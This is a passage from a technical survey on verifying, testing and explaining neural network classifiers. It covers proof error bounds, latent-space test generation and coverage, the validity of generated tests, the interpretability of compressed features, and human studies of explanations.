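### When small errors add up

The attention matrix is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by approximating each of the four separately, without multiplying them out. The true error in the product is small, but the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

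For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 if nothing is known about the signs. Multiplying bounds through the layers of a network loosens the final bound in the same way, as with the Lipschitz constants used to bound the effect of reconstruction errors. Multiplying out the four matrices would show that most of the errors cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation.

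This may be a serious obstacle for larger models, because errors can accumulate over many more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof. Their own models lack the non-linear layers that make up much of an ordinary transformer, and the task is simple enough to check exhaustively, though they repeated the analysis on 604 more models with sequences of other lengths.

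Proof length may soon matter for standard verifiers too. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output a proof whenever they declare a property true, so that others can check the result without trusting the tool.

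## Generating and measuring tests in latent space

Many classifiers are too large for the proofs described so far, so developers test them instead. A test consists of an image and the class the classifier should return. Developers usually set some images aside for testing before training, but these may include few unusual cases, and collecting and labelling more is expensive.

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) generates new images by searching the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), where most points decode to something plausible. Generating images pixel by pixel works poorly, because random values give static and small random changes to a real image give nearly the same image.

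Testers can also use a latent space to measure how varied a test set is. If each of 784 pixels has ten bins of grey values, there are 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and any test set leaves practically all of them empty. Eight latent coordinates with ten bins each have 10⁸ cells, which is still too many if a person has to check the labels. A tester can instead cover only the combinations of bins for each pair of coordinates. Eight coordinates form 28 pairs, each with 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, for a total of 2,800. Each image covers 28 of these, so covering them all takes at least 100 images.

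### Searching for errors

A search usually starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes how SINVAD changes that image. In outline, the search goes as follows.

1. Encode the image.
2. Add a random number to one of its latent coordinates.
3. Decode the new point and run the classifier on the resulting image.
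4. Keep changes that bring the classifier closer to a different answer, and repeat until the predicted class changes.

This search needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works for classifiers whose internals are hidden. With access to the network, a tester can calculate which latent change would do the most harm. In their 2025 conference paper *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues do this with a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives the desired class along with the latent point. The method detected faults that they had deliberately planted in a network to test it.

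The length of the shortest latent change that alters a classifier's prediction can also measure its robustness. Buzhinsky and colleagues estimated this length for 15 small classifiers: five that recognize digits, five that classify faces as male or female, and five that distinguish bedrooms from churches. They trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a changed image should keep its label.

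A latent point that moves too far from the origin can end up where the decoder has had little training. To prevent this, Buzhinsky and colleagues shrink the point l when they add a change δ:

l′ = (l + εδ) / √(1 + ε²).

If the coordinates of l and δ follow independent standard normal distributions, each coordinate of l + εδ has variance 1 + ε², and dividing by √(1 + ε²) brings the variance back to 1. With ε = 1, this division shrinks the original point l by 29%.

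The table compares ordinary training with training on noisy images, for ε = 1. The last two columns give the average length of the shortest change found, divided by the square root of the number of pixel values or latent coordinates.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Shortest pixel change | Shortest latent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.091 |
| Faces | Noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.084 |
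| Scenes | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | Noisy images | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.084 |

Training on noisy images made the classifiers three to five times as robust to pixel changes but slightly less robust to latent ones. Across all ten face and scene classifiers, latent robustness rose with ordinary accuracy but was not positively linked to pixel robustness. Developers therefore can't assume that a classifier made robust to pixel noise is also robust to natural variation.

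Ten classifiers are a small sample, however, and the search may have missed shorter changes. Some of the errors may also come from the decoder. With less shrinking (ε = 0.5), about half of the shortest changes for faces produced visible flaws in the image. For digits, the changes were so large that they fell outside the region where the decoders had been trained to generate images.

### Measuring coverage

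Software testers often measure what share of a program's code their tests execute. The counterpart for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. It turned out to be a poor guide. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that full coverage is easy to achieve, even for a network that trivial adversarial examples can fool.

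Invalid images can also raise neuron coverage. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) tested a small digit classifier with DeepXplore, a tool that alters pixels to cause errors and activate more neurons. The first 100 valid tests covered 69% of the neurons. Adding 100 tests that failed the researchers' validity check raised coverage to 81%.

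*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) proposed measuring coverage in the latent space of a VAE instead. It divides each latent coordinate into k sections of equal probability and requires a test in every combination of sections. With four sections, the boundaries for a standard normal coordinate would be −0.67, 0 and 0.67. But this can take far too many tests. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) puts the number of combinations at around 10⁸¹ for several of its datasets.

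Their own method counts only combinations of a few coordinates:

1. Discard test images that a separate detector judges to be unlike the training data.
2. Encode the remaining images, and discard any whose latent points are too improbable.
3. Ignore latent coordinates that carry almost no information about the image.
4. Replace each remaining coordinate with the number of its bin.
5. List every combination of t bins that occurs in at least one image.
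6. Divide the length of this list by the number of combinations that could occur.

For simple shapes on a 64 × 64 grid, the VAE learned six coordinates. Five roughly matched horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth had no visible effect. Coverage of the five useful coordinates is easy to interpret, but the method doesn't require coordinates that a person can name.

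Pairwise coverage (t = 2) requires the tests to include every combination of bins for any two coordinates. Suppose three coordinates describe a digit's slant, thickness and size, and each has a low bin (L) and a high bin (H). The four tests LLL, LHH, HLH and HHL achieve full pairwise coverage, whereas testing every combination of all three coordinates would take eight. If the classifier fails on all strongly slanted digits, or on all digits that are both slanted and thick, at least one of the four tests falls in the failing region. If it fails only on digits that are slanted, thick and large, none of the tests falls in that region, even though pairwise coverage is 100%.

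*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) cites evidence from conventional software that high assurance does not require testing every combination of values. The same may not be true of latent coordinates, because a VAE can mix several properties in each one. If slant and thickness both depend on the same three coordinates, a failure on slanted, thick digits may occur only at a particular combination of all three, which pairwise coverage can miss.

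The same issue arises when people choose the factors themselves. *M³-Test* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images by altering the image and the question together. If the two factors are "image variant" and "question variant", pairwise coverage requires every combination of the two. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, pairwise coverage requires far fewer tests but gives a weaker guarantee. *M³-Test* therefore judges a test set by the failures it exposes instead of by coverage alone.

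### Generating tests to fill the bins

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bins to generate tests. It first computes a covering array, a table in which each row assigns a bin to every latent coordinate and the rows together include every combination of t bins. For each row, it then picks a point from the cell that the row describes and decodes it.

The experiment on digits used nine latent coordinates, each divided into 20 bins, and covered combinations of three coordinates at a time. Nine coordinates form 84 triples, and each triple has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of bins, which makes 672,000 in total. About 14,700 images covered every combination within the central 99% of the latent distribution. The table of bins doesn't depend on what the coordinates mean, so testers can reuse it for any dataset with the same number of latent coordinates, and they can shuffle its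 columns to get new tests.

Since the new images have no labels, Dola and colleagues ran two classifiers on each image and counted every disagreement as a fault. They repeated this for less probable parts of the latent space.

| Part of the latent distribution | Disagreements on digits | Disagreements on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Central 99% | 5% | 24% |
| Between 99% and 99.99% | 11% | 26% |
| Between 99.99% and 99.9999% | 20% | 27% |

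Dola and colleagues conclude that rare inputs reveal more faults, at least for digits. When two classifiers disagree about a clear image, at least one must be wrong. But counting disagreements misses images that both classifiers mislabel in the same way, and it includes images that have no clear label. The two digit classifiers have test accuracies of 99.05% and 98.53%, so they can disagree on at most 2.4% of the real test images. The higher disagreement rates on generated images could mean that these images are harder, more often ambiguous, or both.

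The rates also do not estimate how often a classifier fails in use, because the tests deliberately over-represent rare cases. The outermost region in the table contains about 0.01% of the latent distribution. If the classifiers disagreed on 20% of random images from that region, those disagreements would account for about one in 50,000 images overall.

CIT4DNN found 6.5 times as many disagreements as SINVAD and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs, it found 111 times as many. The result is fair for a developer who wants many varied tests, although SINVAD was not designed to target rare regions.

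Newer image generators, such as diffusion models, fit this approach less well. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. In the basic form, the noise has as many values as the image, and versions that work on compressed images typically still use thousands. Testers can use diffusion models to generate realistic images, but coverage is harder to count without a short list of coordinates.

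### Finding out what failures have in common

After finding hundreds of failures, a developer needs to know what causes them. Dimensionality reduction can help to sort them into groups:

1. Collect the images that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Run each image through a network trained on general photographs, such as VGG-16, and record some of its activations as a list of features.
3. Shorten this list with PCA or with UMAP, a non-linear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
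4. Group nearby points with a clustering algorithm. DBSCAN, for example, looks for densely populated areas and leaves isolated points ungrouped.
5. Show images from each group to a person, who tries to name what they share.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compared 99 versions of this procedure on six networks for cars. The best version used VGG-16 without further training, then UMAP and DBSCAN. Even when the images from particular failure scenarios made up only 5% to 10% of the total, it found groups for 90% of the scenarios. Typically, more than 70% of the images in such a group had the same problem.

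*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also chose UMAP, to reduce 512 features from VGG-16 and two from the tested network. It argues that PCA handles non-linear relationships poorly and that t-SNE takes more computation. UMAP can distort the distances between groups, but this matters less here because a person looks at the images before drawing a conclusion.

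A person may not need many images to identify the common cause of a group of failures. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) gave people this task in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*. According to Riccio and Tonella, sets of five images worked no worse than sets of 10 to 15.

However, a shared property isn't necessarily the cause. If night scenes make up 80% of both the failures in a group and the correctly classified images, their frequency doesn't suggest that darkness caused the failures. The groups also depend on which images have similar VGG-16 features, and that similarity may be irrelevant to the classifier under test. A developer can check a suspected cause by changing only that property, for example by brightening the images, and running the classifier again.

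### Unrecognizable images and wrong labels

A failed test is evidence of an error only if the image is recognizable and the expected label is correct. Generated tests often violate one of these conditions.

Dola and colleagues examined three tools that generate tests by altering pixels, and judged 42% of the tests invalid on average. They used a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier, and counted an image as invalid if the VAE assigned too low a probability to reconstructing it. For digits, they chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothing.

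They then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search objective, so the search favoured images the VAE could reconstruct. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

However, the VAE is not always a reliable measure of validity. Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to classify images from five test generators or mark them as invalid. Each generator had produced 100 digits and 100 house numbers, and four had also produced 20 ImageNet photographs each. Every image started as a 5 or a pizza, but the tested classifier no longer recognized it as one. Two people judged each image, and the study excluded images if they disagreed about validity.

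The VAE-based validity check of Dola and colleagues can be stricter than human judgment. It accepted only 37% of the digits generated by DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to the pixels, whereas people accepted all of them. Real MNIST digits have a completely black background, so the VAE scores even slight noise there as abnormal. The figure of 42% invalid tests, which includes those from DLFuzz, is therefore probably too high by human standards.

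On ImageNet, the same check accepted every image, including some that people considered meaningless. Riccio and Tonella suggest that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to reconstruct edges and textures in almost any arrangement. Across all datasets, this check and a similar one matched human judgements 78% of the time.

The next table shows the human judgements for DLFuzz and two tools that use a generative model. Feature Perturbations changes the activations in the generator's first layers instead of the latent point. "Label kept" is the share of valid images to which people still gave the original label.

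| Tool | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, a later paper on SINVAD, reports that its latent space matches people's idea of realistic images well. The table supports this for digits and house numbers, but many of the realistic images show a different digit from the one expected. People agreed that 67 of SINVAD's 100 supposed errors on house numbers were valid images, but only about six of those 67 still showed a 5. The ImageNet figures for SINVAD are less reliable because the two judges agreed on only ten images.

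Searching for misclassified images makes the problem worse. Suppose a program generates 1,000 images by altering a 5, and 100 of them become clear 6s. A classifier with 99% accuracy gets about 99 of these right, but the program records them as errors because they are still labelled 5. The classifier makes about nine real mistakes on the other 900 images. Over 90% of the recorded errors are therefore false alarms, and the share would be even higher with a better classifier. An earlier study by Riccio and Tonella found a similar pattern, with error-triggering images more often invalid when the classifier was good.

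Riccio and Tonella think that SINVAD does worse than Feature Perturbations on house numbers and ImageNet because SINVAD does not keep the generator's activations within the range seen in training. Conditional decoders and separate decoders for each class should also reduce wrong labels, though Fijalkow and Gupta found that their class-specific generators still occasionally produced an illegible or wrong digit. The most reliable remedy is to have people check the failures, which is much less work than labelling all the generated images because a good classifier should fail on few of them.

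### What full coverage leaves out

A decoder learns from its training data how images can vary. If no training image shows a 7 with a crossbar, the decoder will probably never generate one, and a test set can reach 100% latent coverage without including any. Adding real images of crossed 7s to the test set may not affect the measured coverage. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that a VAE's latent space can only represent inputs from the distribution it was trained on. The coverage method of Dola and colleagues therefore filters out unfamiliar images before counting, and it might filter out crossed 7s.

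The "rare" inputs in CIT4DNN are rare in the narrower sense that they lie far from the centre of the latent distribution. They mostly represent extreme or unusual combinations of properties that the VAE has learned. Dola and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. A decoder trained on separate images of white lorries and bright skies might be able to combine them, but it probably could not if its training data contained no white lorries.

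Full coverage does not prove that the classifier is correct, even on the images that the decoder can produce. Nine coordinates with 20 bins each give 20⁹, or about 500 billion, cells. The 14,700 digit tests that covered all the triples fell in at most one cell in 30 million, with only one point in each. The classifier could fail in any untested cell, or at another point in a tested one.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) likewise concludes that testing with generative models finds more meaningful faults but cannot guarantee safety. Checking every point in a latent region requires a verifier, as in the decoder-based proofs.

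## Whether compressed features can explain a decision

Unlike a proof or a test, an explanation needs latent axes that its reader can interpret. If a bank tells a loan applicant that "component 4 was too low", the applicant learns nothing unless someone can say what component 4 measures.

### Ten weights and 784 pixels

Suppose a digit classifier reduces each image x to ten PCA coordinates Uᵀx, where the columns of U are the components, and computes the score v · Uᵀx + b. Subtracting the average image first would only change the constant b. As with the sparse components, the score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, since v · Uᵀx = (Uv) · x. The ten numbers in v are a short explanation only for someone who already knows what the 7,840 entries of U represent.

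With the four-pixel components p₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and p₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½) and component weights v = (2, 1), the pixel weights are (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a classifier with two component weights depends on all four pixels. Sometimes entries cancel, as they did for pixels 3 and 4 when v = (1, 1), and "pixel 1 plus pixel 2" is then a simpler description than any in terms of components.

An attribution divides a score among the inputs, and the same formula carries it from the compressed coordinates back through the encoder to the pixels. Suppose an image differs from the average by (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Both of its compressed coordinates are 0.2, so with v = (2, 1) they contribute 0.4 and 0.2 to the score. The four pixels contribute 0.45, 0.15, −0.05 and 0.05, which also add up to 0.6. This calculation is exact for a linear encoder.

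PCA simplifies the classifier by requiring the pixel weights to be a mixture of ten fixed patterns, but it does not reduce the number of pixels the decision depends on.

### Components made to be readable

People usually interpret a component by its loadings, which are the weights it gives to the original inputs (some authors also multiply these weights by the component's standard deviation). This approach worked for the fossil teeth, where nine loadings of the same sign suggested "size".

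When a component has hundreds of loadings, readers tend to look only at the largest, which can be misleading. Suppose four loadings are 0.25 and the other 780 are about 0.031 in magnitude, some positive and some negative. Changing the four pixels with the largest loadings by 0.1 each moves the coordinate by at most 0.1, but changing the other 780 by the same amount can move it by 2.4.

PCA can also produce contrasts that do not correspond to any part of the image. If all loadings of the first component are positive, every later component must have both positive and negative loadings to be perpendicular to it. Suppose four-pixel images consist of two strokes, one covering pixels 1 and 2 and the other covering pixels 3 and 4. If the strokes vary equally and tend to be bright together, the components are p₁ and p₂, which measure overall brightness and the difference between the strokes rather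 than either stroke alone.

Sparse PCA makes components easier to read because each one uses fewer inputs, but it keeps less variance with the same number of components, and the best solution is much harder to compute. The classifier as a whole may not become any sparser. With about 39 pixels per component, as in the MNIST experiments of Steunou and colleagues, 100 components contain about 3,900 non-zero loadings, almost five times the number of pixels in a digit image.

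Non-negative matrix factorization approximates each image as a sum of patterns, with no negative numbers in the patterns or their amounts. Since nothing can cancel, the patterns often resemble parts. In the stroke example it finds the two strokes, provided that some images contain only one of them. However, the data must be non-negative, and the reconstruction error is usually larger than without the restriction. Different starting values can lead to different patterns, and encoding a new image requires an optimization instead of one multiplication. (Sparse autoencoders try to make features readable by lengthening the description instead of shortening it.)

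### The same classifier with different features

Even if every component has a convincing name, the names may not be the only possible ones. Let R be a rotation of the latent space, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Replace the components U with UR and the weights v with Rᵀv. The new score is

(Rᵀv) · (UR)ᵀx = vᵀRRᵀUᵀx = v · Uᵀx,

which is the old score. The reconstruction URRᵀUᵀx also equals the old one, UUᵀx. Every prediction and every reconstruction error stays the same, but the features are different.

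In the four-pixel example, rotating p₁ and p₂ by 45° turns them into the two strokes, (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and changes the weights v from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41). Overall brightness and the difference between the strokes matter equally in the original description, but only one stroke matters in the rotated one.

The rotation also changes the explanation of a single decision. If an image has coordinates 3 and 1 along p₁ and p₂, the two features contribute 3 and 1 to its score of 4. After the rotation, one feature contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing. Both explanations are correct, so we can't use agreement with the classifier to decide which features to name.

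PCA chooses its axes by convention, ordering them by variance. This determines each axis up to its sign, unless two variances are equal. If the two strokes varied independently and by the same amount, any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane would serve equally well. When two variances are merely close, a new sample of images may give noticeably different axes. Even when PCA determines an axis uniquely, the axis may have no meaning.

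An ordinary autoencoder has no such convention, so nothing in its training favours axes that a person could name.

### Looking for meaningful axes without labels

A latent space is disentangled if each factor that varies in the data, such as an object's size or position, has its own latent number. Many methods are designed to learn such a space without labels, usually by training a VAE with an extra penalty that makes its latent numbers more independent.

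Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independent coordinates need not be meaningful. For any latent distribution with a probability density and at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many reversible functions mix all the coordinates with one another but leave the distribution unchanged. With a matching change to the decoder, the mixed coordinates generate exactly the same distribution of images, so no method that uses only the images can identify the meaningful coordinates.

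For example, let slant s and thickness t be independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. Then (s + t)/√2 and (t − s)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution, although each mixes slant with thickness. The theorem extends this beyond normal distributions by converting each coordinate to a normal one, rotating, and converting back.

The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because the structure of real images and network architectures might favour the right axes. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven datasets with known factors.

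The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the good models.

Settings that worked well for one dataset and measure were not much help when both changed. When the researchers used labels to choose the best settings for one dataset and measure, a new model with these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 81% of the time. With a different dataset and a different measure, this fell to 55%, little better than chance. The measures are also in doubt, because what counts as disentangled sometimes differs between them, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study.

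Weak supervision, meaning a small amount of information about the factors, can remove the ambiguity. Suppose someone supplies pairs of images that differ only in slant. If the axes are slant and thickness, one latent number stays constant within each pair, but if the axes mix the two, both numbers change. Locatello and colleagues recommend using such groupings, or the order of frames in a video, rather than images alone. Later work by Ross and colleagues, described below, found that people understood a latent space much better when it had been trained with digit labels.

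### Explanations made of decoded images

Some methods show people decoded images instead of naming the axes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) present one such method, ABELE, in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. It explains one decision at a time with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near a given image.

1. Encode the image. The latent space has four dimensions for digits, eight for clothing and 16 for CIFAR-10 photographs.
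2. Generate nearby latent points, some that decode to images of the same class and some that decode to images of other classes.
3. Discard points that a separately trained network judges to be implausible, and decode the rest.
4. Run the classifier on the decoded images and record its answers.
5. Train a decision tree to predict these answers from the latent numbers.
6. Find the tree's rule for the original image and the closest rules for other classes. Decode new points that satisfy these rules, and show them as examples and counterexamples.

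The rules would be useless to most readers because they consist of conditions such as "latent number 2 is above 0.7". The example images can be informative, though. For one handwritten 9, they showed that the classifier still labels shapes close to a 4 as 9s as long as the top of the loop stays closed.

Guidotti and colleagues compared ABELE with LIME, which hides patches of an image and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. ABELE imitated random forests more accurately on all three datasets, while LIME was slightly more accurate for neural networks but less consistent. They scored each method on the images that method had generated, so ABELE's scores apply only to images from its decoder. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) applied ABELE to medical images, and *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2025) starts from the same procedure.

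Counterfactual explanations show a changed input that the classifier would have answered differently. Researchers can find one by searching a latent space, as testers do to find errors. The search targets a chosen class and usually penalizes moving too far from the original input. *Latent-CF* (2020), a simple version of this method, requires a separately trained autoencoder and a differentiable classifier.

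In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show why researchers search in latent space. They changed an image of a 9 until a simple classifier was almost certain that it was a 7. Searching directly in pixel space produced an image that still looked like the original 9, but searching in a VAE's latent space produced one that looked much more like a 7.

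### The decoder or the classifier?

The classifier labels both images of the altered 9 as "7", so both are true counterexamples. But the one from the latent space may look like a 7 because the decoder has learned what a 7 looks like. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned this too.

ABELE's heat maps have a similar problem. Guidotti and colleagues compare the original image with decoded examples of the same class and treat the matching areas as ones that must not change. But an area may match because the decoder never varies it. All MNIST digits have black corners, so the decoder will probably leave the corners black, and the map will mark them as essential even if they don't affect the classifier's decision. The decoder is also imprecise, with a typical error on test digits of about 44, apparently in grey levels out of 255.

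Attribution can go wrong in the same way. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) links latent numbers to input features by setting one latent number to a series of values, decoding each result and measuring how much every feature varies. This measures the decoder's behavior, which may differ from the encoder's. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and the encoder copies only the first, so z = x₁. The decoder returns (z, z), so the method links z equally to both features. But changing x₂ alone has no effect on z or on any classifier that uses only z. For a classifier with a built-in encoder, one should therefore calculate how the score responds to each input through the encoder, as in the PCA example.

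Altmeyer and colleagues propose a check for counterfactuals. They use the classifier to generate examples of a class, starting from random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them, with some added noise, to raise the score for that class. A counterfactual's "unfaithfulness" is its average distance from these generated examples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the class.

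They also propose a search method, ECCCo, which favours inputs that the classifier itself associates strongly with the desired class. The table shows results on Californian housing data for two groups of networks, the second of which had learned to model the inputs as well as classify them. Lower values are better.

| Search | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Input-modelling networks: implausibility | Input-modelling networks: unfaithfulness |
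|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| VAE latent space | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo, original features | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| ECCCo, PCA coordinates | 1.20 | 3.88 | 0.60 | 1.28 |

With ordinary networks, using the VAE halves implausibility but reduces unfaithfulness by only 2%, so most of the realism seems to come from the VAE. With the other networks, both measures improve, so a latent search can be faithful if the classifier has learned to represent the data realistically.

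PCA made ECCCo's results more plausible in both cases, but less faithful for the ordinary networks. Altmeyer and colleagues also saw faithfulness fall for a simple digit classifier, and suggest that vulnerable classifiers may be sensitive to variation that the leading components miss. An explanation restricted to those components cannot show this sensitivity.

The measure depends on the chosen distance, requires access to the classifier's gradients, and barely separates the methods on digits, where all average scores were between 0.243 and 0.250. A simpler check is to repeat the search with a second, separately trained decoder. If the two explanations differ, at least part of the difference comes from the decoders.

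An invertible classifier needs no separate decoder that could distort the explanation. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that converts an image into features z through exactly reversible steps, then computes the score w · z + b. Adding αw to the features changes the score by α‖w‖², and running the network backwards gives the corresponding image. However, to restore every image exactly, the network has to keep as many numbers as the image contains, so it does not reduce dimensionality.

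### What people understand

The largest of these experiments with people directly tested the effect of the number of features. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights and others did not, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

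People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more likely to follow those predictions when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This effect almost disappeared when a note pointed out what was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people.

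The two features were floor area and number of bathrooms, which are easy to understand. Each principal component of the same data would mix all eight features, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether compressed features can explain a decision.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, compared two ways of choosing five features for a model. The first took the five most informative features. The second took the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people had rated easiest to understand. For predicting whether someone smokes, the second method replaced two blood measurements with age and weight.

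When 60 participants compared explanations from the two models, they chose the understandable features with an estimated probability of 64.5% for data on telephone customers and about 71.5% for the medical data. Another 59 people rated each explanation separately on a scale from 10 to 50. The average differences were 1.0 and 0.1 points, neither statistically significant. The study measured what people felt they understood and did not test whether they could use it.

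Reducing the medical data to five features may have lowered accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was about 75.5% for both five-feature models, compared with an average of 83% for models with all 24 features. The comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the models differently.

The most detailed evidence on compressed features comes from *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Participants saw a decoded image and a target, and moved sliders for the latent numbers until the two matched. The researchers expected people who understood what the sliders meant to do this faster and more reliably. In the main experiment with handwritten digits, 105 people each worked with one of seven models and up to seven targets. The table shows four of the models, each with five continuous latent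 numbers and 15 participants.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15.5 | 38% |
| VAE | 16.2 | 40% |
| VAE with a penalty for dependence | 25.4 | 62% |
| The same, trained with digit labels | 20.8 | 73% |

The model with the lowest reconstruction error was the hardest to use. In a smaller study, ten students worked with three of the models and labelled the sliders where they could. On average, only 20% of the students could label a given slider of the ordinary autoencoder. For the model trained with digit labels, several students chose the same name for a slider, such as "rotation".

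That model had an advantage because it also had buttons for choosing the digit. The study also excluded people who matched no targets. With ten latent numbers, this removed 58% of the participants using the ordinary autoencoder but only 12% of those using the model with digit labels, so the real gap was probably larger than the reported one (35% against 71%).

The task measures whether people understand a decoder, not whether they understand a classifier's decision. By this standard, SEVIN's claim that its latent regions are interpretable is weaker than it sounds, because the regions have steering labels but nobody tested whether people understand the axes.

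Sixt and colleagues did ask about a classifier, having 240 participants work out which attributes of simple artificial animals influenced its predictions. One group saw "concepts", obtained by factorizing the activations of a hidden layer into ten components and keeping the five most closely related to the classifier's score. Another saw counterfactuals from the invertible network. A third saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score.

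The plain grid worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The concepts may have done poorly because they were only weakly correlated with the decision (0.21 to 0.34).

Two other studies compare kinds of explanation. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to recognize objects from the parts of an image that an explanation had highlighted. They succeeded 89.7% of the time with regions made of geometric shapes and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, an older heat-map method, but found the geometric version easier to interpret. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) asked 23 people to choose between two sets of learned concepts but did not include the original features as an option.

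None of these experiments explained the same classifier to one group using its original features and to another using compressed versions of them, so there is little direct evidence that compression makes decisions easier to understand. An informative experiment would have to ask people to predict the classifier's answers or find its errors, because in *MorphoSHAP* people did not perform best with the explanation they preferred.

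## Whether a low-dimensional summary of hidden states predicts behaviour

Latent features of the input can describe a decision without showing how the network reached it. To study the computation, researchers often compress the network's hidden states, which are lists of its internal activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and apply PCA or singular value decomposition (SVD). Then they plot the activations along the two or three leading directions and colour each point by some property of the input. If the colours separate neatly, this suggests that the network represents the property, and may also hint at how later layers use it.

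This reading assumes that the rest of the network uses the directions with the most variance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding the concepts a network relies on, makes the same assumption by defining a concept's importance as the share of a layer's variance that it explains. But PCA uses no information about the later layers, just as it used none about the classes in the two-variable example.

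### A network that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on small transformers trained to continue strings of brackets. Each closing bracket must have the same type as the latest bracket that is still open, so after "([]{}" only the round bracket can be closed. The training set had 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The researchers measured how often a model predicted the right type for closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening bracket.

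The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. In "([]{}" the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The bracket to close next is the latest opening bracket with the current depth, which here is the first character. A known hand-written transformer program finds this bracket in two layers. The first computes the depth at every position, and the second finds the latest opening bracket at the same depth.

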